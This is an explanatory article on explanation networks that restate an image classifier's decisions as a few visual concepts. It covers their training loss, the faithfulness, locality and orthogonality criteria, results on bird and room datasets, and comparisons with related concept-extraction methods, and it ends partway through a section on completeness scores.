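# Evaluating concept-based explanation networks for image classifiers: faithfulness, locality and orthogonality

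## What an explanation network does and the three criteria it must meet

An explanation network is a small neural network attached to a trained image classifier to restate its decisions in terms of a few visual concepts. It compresses the thousands of numbers in one of the classifier's intermediate layers into about five, then predicts the classifier's output from those five. When the prediction matches and a person can recognise what each number responds to, the network can explain a decision as a field guide would, for example that a bird is a European goldfinch because it has golden feathers and a red forehead. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) proposed the method in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, along with ways to score it for faithfulness, locality and orthogonality.

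Researchers at Oregon State University did the work with funding from the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Qi and Li presented a first version at *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a workshop at the 2017 machine-learning conference NIPS, whose organisers wanted to move from producing explanations to asking what people could do with them. The full article, *Embedding deep networks into visual explanations* (2021), appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and added an improved training objective, a broader set of measurements and a user study. Most of the research dates from 2017 to early 2019, and the article describes it as a first attempt with both successes and failures.

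### From an image to a score

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Qi and colleagues explain two networks from the VGG family. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) presents this family, designed for ImageNet, a photo-recognition contest with 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images. The VGG layout is simple enough to follow from input to output.

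The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the image, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. At every position, the filter multiplies the values under it by its learned weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is an activation, the output of one unit at one place. The first layer has 64 filters, so it turns the image into 64 grids of activations. The next layer's filters slide across those grids instead of the image.

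A pooling layer follows every two to four convolutional layers. It keeps only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the width and height of every grid. Five pooling layers shrink the grids from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, while the number of filters grows from 64 to 512. The last pooling layer outputs 25,088 activations, still arranged by position.

Three fully connected layers follow. Each unit in these layers takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer, wherever in the image they came from. The first two layers have 4,096 units each. The last has one unit per class and outputs the logits, which are the raw class scores. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Qi and colleagues explain the logit rather than the probability because each probability depends on the logits of all the classes. The same goldfinch logit gives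 a high probability when the other logits are low and a lower one when another bird's logit is also high.

Units deeper in the network can respond to more of the image, so an early unit can respond to an edge or a spot of colour, but only a late one can respond to a whole head. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces a given activation. This size is 1 plus, for each layer, the filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides (step sizes) of all earlier layers. In VGG19, which has 19 layers of weights, the first two 3-by-3 convolutions and the first pooling give 1 + 2 + 2 + 1, a patch 6 pixels wide. By the fifth pooling, the receptive field is 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. These sizes are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive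 Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the influence of the pixels follows a bell curve and that the pixels with substantial influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field.

### What a single heat map leaves out

The usual way to explain a CNN's decision is a heat map, an overlay on the image that shows how much credit each pixel is given for the class score. For a photograph of a goldfinch, it might highlight the head and part of the wing. This shows where the evidence is, but it does not separate the head from the wing or give each one's share of the score.

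A heat map also explains only one image at a time. When Qi and colleagues drew ordinary heat maps for pictures of kitchens, the highlighted objects changed from picture to picture, so a viewer could not tell how the network recognises kitchens in general. For pictures of birds, some maps covered only one of the distinctive parts, and others covered many parts at once.

A single heat map can also present one sufficient reason for a classification as though it were the only one. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021), a later paper from the same group, reports a search through 5,000 ImageNet images, each divided into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. The search looked for small sets of patches that, shown alone, kept at least 90% of the network's confidence in the full image. About 30% of the images had more than one such set, even when two sets could share no more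 than one patch.

### The goldfinch example

An explanation network splits the class score before anyone draws a map. Qi and colleagues take the trained CNN (the explained network), freeze its weights, and choose one layer as the attachment layer, written Z. In their main experiments this is the first fully connected layer, so Z is a list of 4,096 numbers. The explanation network converts Z into a handful of concept features E₁ to Eₙ, each a single number meant to stand for one concept, and then predicts the logit as a weighted sum:

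predicted logit = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + … + vₙEₙ

Each product vᵢEᵢ is that feature's contribution to the score, and each feature gets a heat map of its own. (In the original paper the explanation network is an "XNN" and a concept feature an "x-feature".)

For one photograph of a European goldfinch, two concept features dominate. The first contributes 63.1 to the score and is mapped to the yellow plumage, while the second contributes 15.2 and is mapped to the forehead. The same figure in the paper shows a green-tailed towhee, whose two main features fall on the green feathers and the red crown. An earlier preprint by Qi and colleagues gives their contributions as 37.2 and 28.5. These values reveal a difference that the heat maps don't show. The goldfinch's plumage feature supplies about four-fifths of the combined contribution of its two main features, while the towhee's two features contribute more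 evenly.

People supply the phrases "golden feather" and "red forehead". The explanation network never trains on words, attributes or part names, and it outputs only a few numbers with their maps. A viewer studies the maps over several goldfinches, notices what the highlighted regions have in common, and picks a name. That name can be more specific than the maps justify. For "red forehead", the map marks the forehead, but the viewer infers that the network is responding to its redness. The map would look the same if the network were responding to the forehead's texture or to the edge where red meets white.

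### Why the concepts are few, and why nobody lists them in advance

Qi and colleagues want explanations of the form "A is something because of B, C and D", since a reader cannot weigh dozens of factors at once. Earlier methods that worked with the CNN's own units left too many factors. They cite one analysis in which each object class needed at least dozens of filters, and selection methods that kept between 28 and 248 units. To get a shorter list, they train a separate explanation network for each species, which has to reproduce only one logit rather than explain a choice among 200 birds. Five concept features were enough, and when they allowed more, the extra ones received zero weight.

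The other design choice is to let the concepts emerge from the explained network rather than draw them from a list people have prepared. One reason is that the list may not exist. Qi and colleagues give the example of early-stage cancer in medical scans, where a network might pick up a reliable pattern that doctors have no term for. Li adds that people and machines may not reason alike, so a human vocabulary could misdescribe what the machine does. A prepared list also leaves out any cue that nobody thought to include, however much the classifier depends on it. Qi and colleagues argue that methods tied to an existing vocabulary fail to account for a good part of the classifier's output.

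Their results contain two cues of this sort. For bedrooms, one concept feature fell on the bed, as expected, and another fell on rectangles, specifically the corners of picture and window frames. For kitchens, they had expected the stove, but one feature consistently fell on the lamps. Someone listing kitchen concepts probably wouldn't have put lighting near the top.

The drawback is that a discovered concept may mean nothing to a person. The same research group measured this in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked five people to sort heat maps of concept features for 12 bird species into groups and name each group. The maps covered only the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90% of the positive score, on average between one and three features per image. For most species, the annotators left roughly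 20% to 40% of these maps unnamed. Many of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or background with no clear meaning.

The panel had only five annotators, but they largely agreed on which maps to leave out, so the omissions are unlikely to reflect one person's impatience. They agreed less on what to call the maps. For example, one annotator used "Eye" for maps that another divided among "Head", "Eye" and "Head and Wing".

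When a method discovers concepts without a prepared list, researchers also can't check its results against one. They have to define in general terms what makes a set of concepts good, and measure how well the discovered concepts meet that definition.

### The three criteria

The preprint defines three properties. Faithfulness means that the concept features are enough to closely reproduce the prediction of the network being explained. Locality means that each concept is confined to a fairly small region of the image, so that a person can see what it refers to. Orthogonality means that the concepts are as independent of one another as possible, so that different features do not describe the same thing.

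The list of criteria varied somewhat within the group. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues name sparsity, which means that only a few features are active in any one image, instead of locality.

Meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting the others. Suppose all five concept features were copies of the goldfinch logit. A weighted sum of them would reproduce the logit exactly, so the explanation would be faithful. But all five heat maps would be identical, so orthogonality would fail completely and a reader would learn nothing from them. Locality would also fail if that map covered several parts of the bird. Qi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained a network with three concept features only to match the prediction. Two of the features were nearly alike, and only one of the three contributed positively. Their full training objective adds terms to prevent this.

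An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong about the classifier. Suppose an explanation consists of three numbers that track a bird's beak, tail and feet. Each number is local, the three do not overlap, and a viewer could immediately name what each one tracks. But if the classifier recognises goldfinches by wing colour, these numbers cannot recover its logit, so the explanation is not faithful.

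The downy woodpecker is a harder case because it comes from a working explanation network. Males have a red spot on the head and females do not. The first concept feature fell on the red spot in males and on stripes on the head and body in females. Li explains that if half the images of a class show property A, the other half show property B, and either is enough to identify the class, one feature can come to stand for "A or B". Such a feature can still meet the faithfulness and orthogonality criteria, because the prediction stays exact and the feature need not overlap with any other, but no single name fits it. Li reports that this merging was common in the group's experiments and found no training objective that reliably prevents it.

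The locality criterion can also penalize a good concept. The rectangles in the bedroom pictures are easy to understand as a concept, but they are spread over windows and picture frames around the room. The criterion is based on the assumption that CNNs classify by regions and not by the whole image. The ImageNet search gives this assumption reasonable support, because a fifth of the pixels or fewer were enough for a confident prediction in about 80% of the images. For the remaining images, a spread-out explanation may be correct.

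### The birds, the rooms and the networks

To score locality, Qi and colleagues needed images in which people had already marked the parts or objects. They used these marks only to judge where the explanation network's heat maps fall, not to train the network.

The main test set is CUB-200-2011, which Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled from Flickr photographs and describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 images of 200 bird species, with about 60 images for most species. Online workers drew a box around each bird and marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the beak and the wing. Five workers marked each part, and the dataset records the median position. Locality is harder to score with these annotations because a point marks the middle of a wing but not its extent, and because six of the 15 parts are close together on the head.

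The network being explained is a VGG19 already fine-tuned on the 200 bird species. Each of the 200 explanation networks trained on 50 images of its own species and 8,000 of others, with extra weight on the 50 to offset the imbalance. That left only 8 to 10 images of each species for testing, alongside 2,000 of other birds, so the averages over all 200 species are more reliable than the result for any one of them.

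Caltech warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet. VGG networks are usually pretrained on ImageNet, so the classifier may already have been trained on some of its test images. This weakens claims about how well the classifier recognises birds, but it matters less for an explanation network, whose task is to reproduce the classifier's scores even when they are wrong.

The second test set, Places365, consists of scenes. Its categories come from an earlier scene collection called SUN. *Places* (2016) reports that SUN's makers went through 70,000 words to find terms that could complete the phrase "I am in a place". Qi and colleagues used ten kinds of room. Most are domestic, such as kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms, and the rest are from workplaces, hotels and waiting areas. They chose these rooms because enough images of them have object labels from ADE20K, a dataset that marks the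 full outline of each object.

Those outlines are more exact than the bird points, but the labels are very fine-grained, with 173 object categories, including around 15 for the things on a bed. The explained network is a fine-tuned VGG16, which has three fewer convolutional layers than VGG19. There was more data than for the birds. Qi and colleagues trained each room's explanation network on 4,000 images of that room and 20,000 of others, then tested it on about 1,000 more images of that room and 4,000 more of others.

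## Training the explanation network

Qi and colleagues trained a network they call a sparse reconstruction autoencoder (SRAE) on these images of birds and rooms. An autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct the input from that layer. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, the SRAE must also predict the logit from the narrow layer, and it can leave much of its input unreconstructed.

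### From 4,096 activations to five concept features

The SRAE's encoder reduces the 4,096 activations in Z to 800 numbers in its first hidden layer, 100 in the next, and n concept features in the last. For the birds and the rooms, n is 5. The encoder is nonlinear, so a concept feature can respond when two activations are high together and stay low when only one of them is.

The linear predictor computes the predicted logit from the five features, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the 4,096 values of the original Z from the same features. The decoder is used only during training, since an explanation needs only the encoder and the linear predictor.

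The predicted logit is a weighted sum of the features, so all the nonlinear computation is in the encoder. The encoder has about 3.4 million weights (4,096 × 800 + 800 × 100 + 100 × 5), far too many for anyone to read, so the SRAE simplifies only the last step of the calculation. VGG19 uses about 16.8 million weights to get from the same layer to one logit. Since the encoder is an ordinary neural network, a heat-map method can trace a feature back through it and then through the explained network to the pixels.

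### The loss

Training adjusts the encoder, the predictor and the decoder to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss has three terms:

loss = faithfulness + β × reconstruction + η × pull-away

faithfulness = average over training images of (predicted logit − logit)²

reconstruction = average over the dimensions k of Z of ln(1 + q × Qₖ)

pull-away = average over pairs of different features of [Eₗ · Eₘ / (‖Eₗ‖ ‖Eₘ‖)]²

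Qₖ is the decoder's mean squared error on dimension k over all the training images. In the pull-away term, Eₗ is the list of values that feature l takes across the training set. The coefficients β and η weight the reconstruction and pull-away terms, and q shapes the reconstruction penalty. Qi and colleagues chose their parameters by cross-validation on the training set, but they don't report β, η or q. Their earlier preprint also penalizes large weights in the encoder, decoder and predictor, but the journal version's formula omits these penalties.

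### Why matching the logit is not enough

The faithfulness term alone allows the useless solution of copying the logit. If E₁ equals the logit, v₁ is 1 and the other four weights are 0, the error is zero on every image. The explanation then amounts to "this is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high". An encoder can get close to this solution because the explained network computes the logit from the same Z in only two more layers.

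Qi and colleagues conclude from this degenerate solution that a faithful set of five features always exists, because five features can encode the single logit. They also conclude that training for faithfulness alone does not push the network toward more informative features. They describe the concept features as an expansion of the logit into a few more dimensions, and the other loss terms have to make that expansion useful.

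The pull-away term alone cannot prevent the network from copying the logit into one feature, E₁. The other features can then have zero weight and take any values, including values that don't overlap with E₁, so the copied logit can give zero loss on both faithfulness and pull-away.

The reconstruction term penalizes features that only copy the logit, because the decoder needs other information about the image to reconstruct Z. Suppose two goldfinch photographs, one showing the head close up and the other a spread wing, both get a logit of 40, and some unit in Z has an activation of 6 for the head and 0 for the wing. If the decoder receives only the logit, it has to give the same output for both photographs. The output that minimizes the total squared error for that unit is 3, which leaves a squared error of 9 on each. A concept feature that distinguishes heads from wings would let the decoder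 output 6 and 0.

### Rebuilding some of the layer and abandoning the rest

Rebuilding all of Z would cause a different problem. The attachment layer serves all 200 species, and almost all the training images for the goldfinch network show other birds. Much of the variation in Z therefore reflects broad differences, such as whether a bird looks like a duck or a hummingbird. An autoencoder with only five features would have to use some of them for these differences to keep its average error low, even though they have little to do with identifying a goldfinch.

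Qi and colleagues address this with a logarithm in the reconstruction term. For the same total error, it makes the loss lower when the decoder rebuilds one dimension well and the other badly than when it spreads the error evenly. With q = 1 and a two-dimensional layer, squared errors of 0.1 and 9 give a penalty of (ln 1.1 + ln 10) / 2 = 1.20, while errors of 4.55 on each dimension give ln 5.55 = 1.71. An ordinary average of squared errors would be 4.55 in both cases.

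Training moves in this direction because of the slope of the penalty. A small reduction in the error on dimension k lowers its penalty at a rate of q / (1 + q × Qₖ). With q = 1, that rate is 0.91 for the dimension with an error of 0.1 and 0.10 for the one with an error of 9, so the same small improvement lowers the penalty about nine times as much on the first dimension as on the second. With q = 10, the ratio is about 45, so a larger q makes training favor dimensions with low error more strongly. When q is very small, the penalty is nearly proportional to the error, and the SRAE behaves like an autoencoder trained to reconstruct every dimension.

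Training determines which dimensions the network keeps. The logarithm alone favours dimensions that are easy to reconstruct, whether or not they are relevant to classifying goldfinches. Training favours relevant dimensions only because the same five features must also predict the logit. Qi and colleagues argue that using those features for irrelevant dimensions would worsen that prediction, and that encoding the same information in two features would waste space the decoder needs. Both arguments are plausible when five features are barely enough, but weaker when there is room to spare.

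### Keeping the features apart

The pull-away term, which Qi and colleagues borrowed from work on generative adversarial networks, penalises features that rise and fall together. Suppose one feature takes the values (3, 4, 0) over three training images and another takes (4, 3, 0). Multiplying the values for each image and adding the results gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Each vector has length 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), so their cosine is 24 / 25 = 0.96, and its square is 0.92. If the second feature were (0, 0, 5), the squared cosine would be 0. With five features, the term averages the squared cosine over all ten pairs.

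Dividing by the lengths stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's values. Squaring makes two features with exactly opposite values count as duplicates too. The term can also reach zero when positive and negative products cancel, as with (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0), so a low value is weaker evidence of independence than it might seem.

Even all three terms together do not rule out a copied logit. For example, over two images a plumage feature might take the values (3, 0) and a forehead feature (0, 3), with the logit equal to their sum. The explanation network could instead output their sum, (3, 3), and their difference, (3, −3). Weights of 1 on the sum and 0 on the difference predict the logit perfectly. A decoder can recover the original two features by adding and subtracting, so it can rebuild Z just as well. The new features are also orthogonal, since their dot product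 is 9 − 9 = 0. If features can take negative values, the loss is therefore the same for a solution that splits the score into plumage and forehead as for one that just repeats the score.

Training avoided the unhelpful solution for the goldfinch, where two features with different heat maps both made sizeable contributions. But the loss alone cannot explain why training reached this solution instead of the unhelpful one. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on discovering concepts, cites a more general result by Locatello and colleagues that finding meaningful hidden factors without supervision is ill-posed unless the method builds in suitable assumptions.

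The loss also has no term for locality. It doesn't refer to positions in the image, and the attachment layer is fully connected, so its units have no positions either. Qi and colleagues therefore had to measure locality after training. In the preprint, they expect the reconstruction term to improve locality by splitting the prediction into separate aspects.

They also trained networks without some parts of the loss to find out what each part contributes. A plain network has no reconstruction term, so nothing discourages it from copying the logit. A stacked autoencoder keeps the faithfulness term but uses an ordinary reconstruction term for Z, without the logarithm. A classic autoencoder only reconstructs Z, and its features predicted the logit poorly.

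### One class, five features, fifty photographs

An SRAE explains one output or a few. A faithful solution exists when the output has fewer dimensions than the set of concept features, but there is no such guarantee when five features must explain 200 species at once. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) describes FLINT, a system that explains all the classes together through a shared set of features called attributes. On sketches from ten classes, its explanation chose the same class as the classifier only 19.5% of the time with four attributes, compared with 57.6% with eight and 90.8% with 24. In a similar test on handwritten digits with four attributes, each attribute mixed patterns from too many classes for a person to make sense of it.

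Training a separate SRAE for each species avoids this crowding but loses any link between species. If the explained network uses the same units to detect red on a goldfinch's forehead and on a towhee's crown, two separate SRAEs cannot show this. Each SRAE also explains only why its own species scored high or low, which is just part of why one species scored higher than another. For their study with human participants, Qi and colleagues compromised by using one network with seven concept features for four classes.

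They take the zero weights on bird features beyond the fifth as a sign that recognising one species may not depend on many high-level visual features. But a feature can lower the loss by helping the decoder even when the predictor ignores it, so an extra feature may have zero weight for that reason instead. Some features also merge two cues, as in the case of the downy woodpecker, which lowers the number of features with nonzero weight. That number is therefore a rough guide to how many cues the classifier uses.

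The extra weight on the 50 photographs of each species matters because training could otherwise keep the faithfulness term low while failing on the images that need explaining. If the average counted every image equally, missing the logit by 10 on all 50 would add 0.62 to the term, less than the 0.99 added by missing it by 1 on the 8,000 photographs of other birds. Qi and colleagues don't report how large the extra weight is, but each of the 50 photographs would have to count 160 times for the two groups to have equal total weight.

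The published formula shows a plain average, so it is unclear whether the extra weight also applies to the reconstruction errors. If it does not, photographs of other species largely determine which dimensions of Z are worth reconstructing. That would weaken the case that the reconstructed dimensions are the ones that matter for the species in question.

### Other ways to extract concepts

Many methods compress a layer into concepts, and they differ mainly in what the compressed version must preserve. In ICE and CRAFT, two methods that Bhusal and colleagues describe, it only has to resemble the layer. Both use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations, with a row for each image of a class and a column for each unit, as the product of two smaller tables. One describes each concept as a pattern over the units, and the other gives the amount of each concept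 in each image. The method searches for the two tables that minimise the total squared error. No entry can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another.

This objective does not account for how the classifier uses the activations. Suppose the next layer multiplies one unit by 20 and another by 0.01. An error of 0.5 on the first unit changes the score by 10, while an error of 5 on the second changes it by 0.05. Yet the second error adds a hundred times as much to the squared error, so the factorisation gives more weight to reducing it, even though it has far less effect on the score.

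Bhusal and colleagues tested for this by taking images that a classifier had classified correctly, replacing their activations with the rebuilt versions, and running the rest of the classifier. With CRAFT's concepts, only 40% of the train images were still classified as trains.

Their own method, FACE, keeps the factorisation but adds a penalty when the rebuilt activations change the class probabilities. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to at most the square root of twice the divergence. A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the total change to 0.2, so no single class can gain or lose more than 0.1. The classifier still got every image right when using FACE's rebuilt activations. FACE is trained for something close to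 this, so the result shows that the penalty works but is weaker evidence that the concepts are better in other ways.

The choice of objective can change the explanation. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, and FACE's was the fur on the body. FACE and the SRAE both combine reconstruction with a check on the output, but FACE sends its reconstructed activations through the classifier's remaining layers, while the SRAE bypasses those layers and learns a new linear predictor. An SRAE can therefore predict the logit without reconstructing most of Z, whereas in FACE anything the concepts miss directly affects the prediction.

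Sparse autoencoders rebuild the whole layer from a large dictionary of features and penalise having many features active at once. In the SRAE, sparsity instead concerns which dimensions of Z are rebuilt, and all five features can be active on every image. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, used a sparse autoencoder on a classifier of census records, expanding a layer of 7 units into 21 features, of which about 8 were active for a typical record. The autoencoder's training objective did not include the classifier's predictions, so they then retrained the final layer to work from the rebuilt activations. This produces an accurate, interpretable new classifier, but an explanation of an existing classifier has to keep its final layer unchanged.

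The explainer network in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) resembles the SRAE more closely. It attaches to a convolutional layer of a fixed CNN and also has an encoder and a decoder. But its decoder reconstructs the CNN's two later fully connected layers, so the explainer does not have to keep information that the CNN discards before those layers. This is another way to deal with irrelevant content, though the later layers are still shared by all classes.

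Zhang and colleagues also build locality into the loss, which rewards each of the explainer's filters for being active at a single spot in its activation grid when the object is present and inactive when it is not. Object parts alone cannot rebuild everything, so a second track carries textures and other remaining information, and the loss penalizes relying on it. The share that passes through the part filters roughly indicates how much of the layer the parts account for. For birds it was 96% with VGG16 but only 58% with AlexNet, an older CNN. The drawback is a longer explanation, since the explainer has hundreds of filters and an SRAE has five features.

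An explanation network can still learn a useless solution when it is given a prepared list of concepts. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) start with detectors for known concepts, such as the parts of an animal, and train a network to weight the concepts so that their weighted sum matches the classifier's score. The weights can differ from image to image, because a classifier might rely on the head of a standing bird and the wings of a flying one. But this also lets the network match each score using only one concept. If the head detector outputs 0.5 and the score is 20, the network can reproduce the score exactly by giving the head a weight of 40 and every other concept a weight of zero.

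Chen and colleagues found that training tends to settle on very few concepts in this way. They counter it by pulling the weights towards rough estimates of how strongly each concept affects the score. The pull weakens during training, falling to a tenth of its initial strength by the hundredth pass through the data. The SRAE prevents this shortcut by using the same weights for every image, but its features can change during training and copy the score themselves.

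FLINT differs most from the SRAE because it trains the classifier and the explanation together. Its loss rewards agreement with the classifier's output and accurate reconstruction of the input image itself from the attributes. Instead of a pull-away term, it has two entropy terms, which encourage few attributes to be active on any one image but many across a batch. Joint training had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier scored 84.5%, against 84.7% when trained alone. Because joint training changes the classifier, this form of FLINT cannot explain one that is already in use.

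Parekh and colleagues found the same degenerate solution as Qi and colleagues. When the loss put too much weight on matching the output, or when the attributes drew on the last block of convolutional layers, each attribute became active for just one class and only one was active on any image, so the attributes were just the class scores in a different order. The loss already included a reconstruction term, which is consistent with the view that such a term discourages copying but doesn't rule it out.

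Parekh and colleagues also tried removing the reconstruction term. The explanations stayed short, but most attributes no longer responded to any consistent pattern that a person could see. They judged this by eye, but it supports Qi and colleagues' decision to include a decoder. FLINT can also explain a fixed classifier, which makes it more like the SRAE. For that version, Parekh and colleagues kept nearly all their settings, but on CIFAR-10 they had to halve the weight on matching the output to stop the attributes from turning into class scores again.

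## Measuring how closely the explanation reproduces the prediction

A low faithfulness loss on the training images may only mean that the explanation network has memorised them. Qi and colleagues therefore test faithfulness on images it has not seen. They measure how far the network's predicted logit is from the classifier's real one and check whether the difference would change the classifier's answer.

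### The two scores

error = average over test images of |predicted logit − logit|

class agreement = share of test images whose predicted class stays the same when the predicted logit replaces the real one

The error is in the same units as the logit, so it is easy to interpret. It uses the absolute value of each difference, while the training loss squares it, so rare large misses affect the error less than the loss. For example, errors of 3, 3, 3 and 3 on four images have the same average as errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9, but the averages of their squares are 9 and 21.

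To compute class agreement, Qi and colleagues take the classifier's logits for an image, replace only the logit they are explaining with the explanation network's prediction, and check which class now has the highest value. Suppose a goldfinch photograph has a logit of 12.0 for goldfinch and 11.8 for the closest rival. If the explanation network predicts 11.5 for goldfinch, the error is only 0.5, but the label changes to the rival class. If the rival's logit were 4.0, the prediction could be almost 8 too low without changing the label.

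For photographs of other birds, only an overestimate can change the label. If a photograph of a duck has a logit of 30 for its own species and 3 for goldfinch, the explanation network would have to overestimate the goldfinch logit by more than 27 to change the label. Class agreement therefore depends on the gap between the goldfinch logit and the highest other logit, as well as on the size of the error.

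### Results for birds and rooms

The table shows the test results, averaged over the 200 bird species and the ten kinds of room. It compares the SRAE with three networks trained without parts of its loss, and with Lasso, a regression method that selects existing units of Z instead of combining them into new features.

| Method | Error, birds | Class agreement, birds | Error, rooms | Class agreement, rooms |
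|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 0.166 | 99.99% | 1.03 | 94.8% |
| Plain network (no reconstruction) | 0.130 | 100.0% | 0.87 | 94.9% |
| Stacked autoencoder (ordinary reconstruction) | 0.198 | 99.98% | 1.55 | 93.3% |
| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.5% | 4.34 | 88.6% |
| Classic autoencoder (reconstruction only) | 4.00 | 69.3% | 4.66 | 88.4% |

The bird logits usually lie between 0 and 50, so the SRAE's average error is about a third of one percent of that range. Qi and colleagues write that only one or two examples switched labels. This doesn't quite match the table, where 99.99% agreement over roughly 400,000 test predictions would mean about 40 switched labels, but both numbers are very small.

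The SRAE's error was about six times as large for the rooms as for the birds, but Qi and colleagues don't give the range of the room logits, so the two errors are not directly comparable. About one room image in 19 switched labels. This may be partly because the ten rooms include pairs, such as office and home office or bedroom and hotel room, that a classifier could easily score almost equally.

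Some of the SRAE's test error comes from overfitting. Its error on the training images was 0.081 for birds and 0.55 for rooms, about half the test error in both cases. Lasso and the classic autoencoder had nearly the same error on training and test images, so they cannot fit the logit even in training.

Adding partial reconstruction and the pull-away term to the plain network's loss raised the test error by 27% for birds and 17% for rooms, with almost no effect on class agreement. Ordinary reconstruction of the whole layer raised the error more. The SRAE's error was 16% lower than the stacked autoencoder's for birds and 34% lower for rooms, which supports the argument that five features are too few to describe everything in Z and still reproduce the prediction closely.

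The plain network has the best scores, even though its features can simply copy the logit. A low error is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Both scores also apply to the sum of all five contributions, but a reader may look only at the largest ones. In the goldfinch example, the two largest contributions, 63.1 and 15.2, add up to 78.3. Either that photograph's logit is far above the usual range, or the other three features together subtract at least 28. In the second case, the yellow plumage and red forehead would only partly explain the logit, even though the full explanation was accurate.

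### How much the averages can hide

Even a useless explanation network would score high on class agreement for the birds, because each test set has only 8 to 10 photographs of the explained species and 2,000 of other birds. If a network for goldfinches always predicted an extremely low logit, the label would change only on photographs that the classifier had called goldfinches. With nine goldfinches and a classifier that labels everything correctly, class agreement would be 2,000 / 2,009, or 99.6%. The baseline for the SRAE's 99.99% is therefore 99.6%.

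Lasso and the classic autoencoder scored far below this floor. If every image counts equally, as in the published formula, their estimates must have put the explained species above the actual top-scoring species on more than a quarter of the photographs of other birds. The extra training weight on the explained species' own photographs could cause this, since it pulls a poor predictor's estimates upwards. Alternatively, the reported averages may give those photographs more weight than the formula does, which would lower the floor.

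The average error hides just as much, because missing the logit by 20 on all nine goldfinches would add only 0.09 to the average over 2,009 photographs. An average error of 0.166 therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions for the goldfinches. Class agreement gives some reassurance. About 1,800 test photographs show a bird of the explained species, and even if all of the roughly 40 switched labels were among them, about 98% would have kept their label. Reporting the error separately for these photographs would have shown how accurate the predictions are for the explained species.

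The baseline is lower for the rooms because about 1,000 of the 5,000 test images show the explained room. If the classifier labelled every image correctly, an explanation that always predicted a very low logit would reach 80%. The classic autoencoder's 88.4% is not far above that, and the SRAE has fewer than half as many disagreements as the classic autoencoder.

Qi and colleagues don't report the error of a predictor that outputs the same number for every image. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether an error of 4 means that the classic autoencoder's features contain a little information about the logit or almost none.

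### Why selecting existing units falls short

An explanation made of the classifier's existing units would be simpler than one made of newly learned features. Lasso selects such units by fitting a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations to the logit, with a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and Lasso keeps only the units with nonzero weights. A smaller α keeps more units.

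For 30 randomly chosen bird species, the test error was 3.70 with an average of 8 units, 2.99 with 21, 1.84 with 68 and 1.03 with 232. Even with 232 units, the error was about six times the SRAE's average over all 200 species. For the rooms, the error fell from 4.34 with 5 units to 2.34 with 283 and 1.31 with 1,782. Those 1,782 units make up more than two-fifths of the layer, but their error is still higher than that of an SRAE with five features.

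This is probably because the relevant information is spread thinly over many units. Suppose 400 units each respond to golden plumage, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging five selected units reduces the noise to 2 / √5, or 0.89, while averaging all 400 reduces it to 2 / √400, or 0.1. A learned concept feature can average all 400 units and still count as one feature, whereas a selection of five units ignores the other 395.

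Lasso and the SRAE also differ in ways other than selection. Lasso predicts with a weighted sum, while the SRAE's encoder and the classifier's remaining layers are nonlinear. Lasso's penalty also shrinks the weights of the units it keeps, so refitting those weights without a penalty would probably lower the error of the small selections. But the room results suggest that the number of units matters most, because a weighted sum with enough units came fairly close to the SRAE.

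Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, used a similar method to select filters from all the layers of a network, but fitted the weighted sum to the images' class labels instead of the network's logits. Setting the selected filters to zero reduced the network's accuracy more than removing random ones, so selection can find units that matter to the classifier. The method selected dozens or hundreds of filters, which is a difficulty, but these totals are for whole datasets and don't show how many a single class needs.

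### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score of the same kind for a single set of concepts that covers all the classes. They represent each concept as a direction in one of the classifier's layers, with one weight for each unit. The concept's strength in a part of the image is the weighted sum of the activations there, or zero if the sum is below a threshold. A small network with 500 hidden units learns to turn these strengths back into activations, and the classifier's remaining layers make a prediction from those activations.

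completeness = (accuracy using the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (classifier's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

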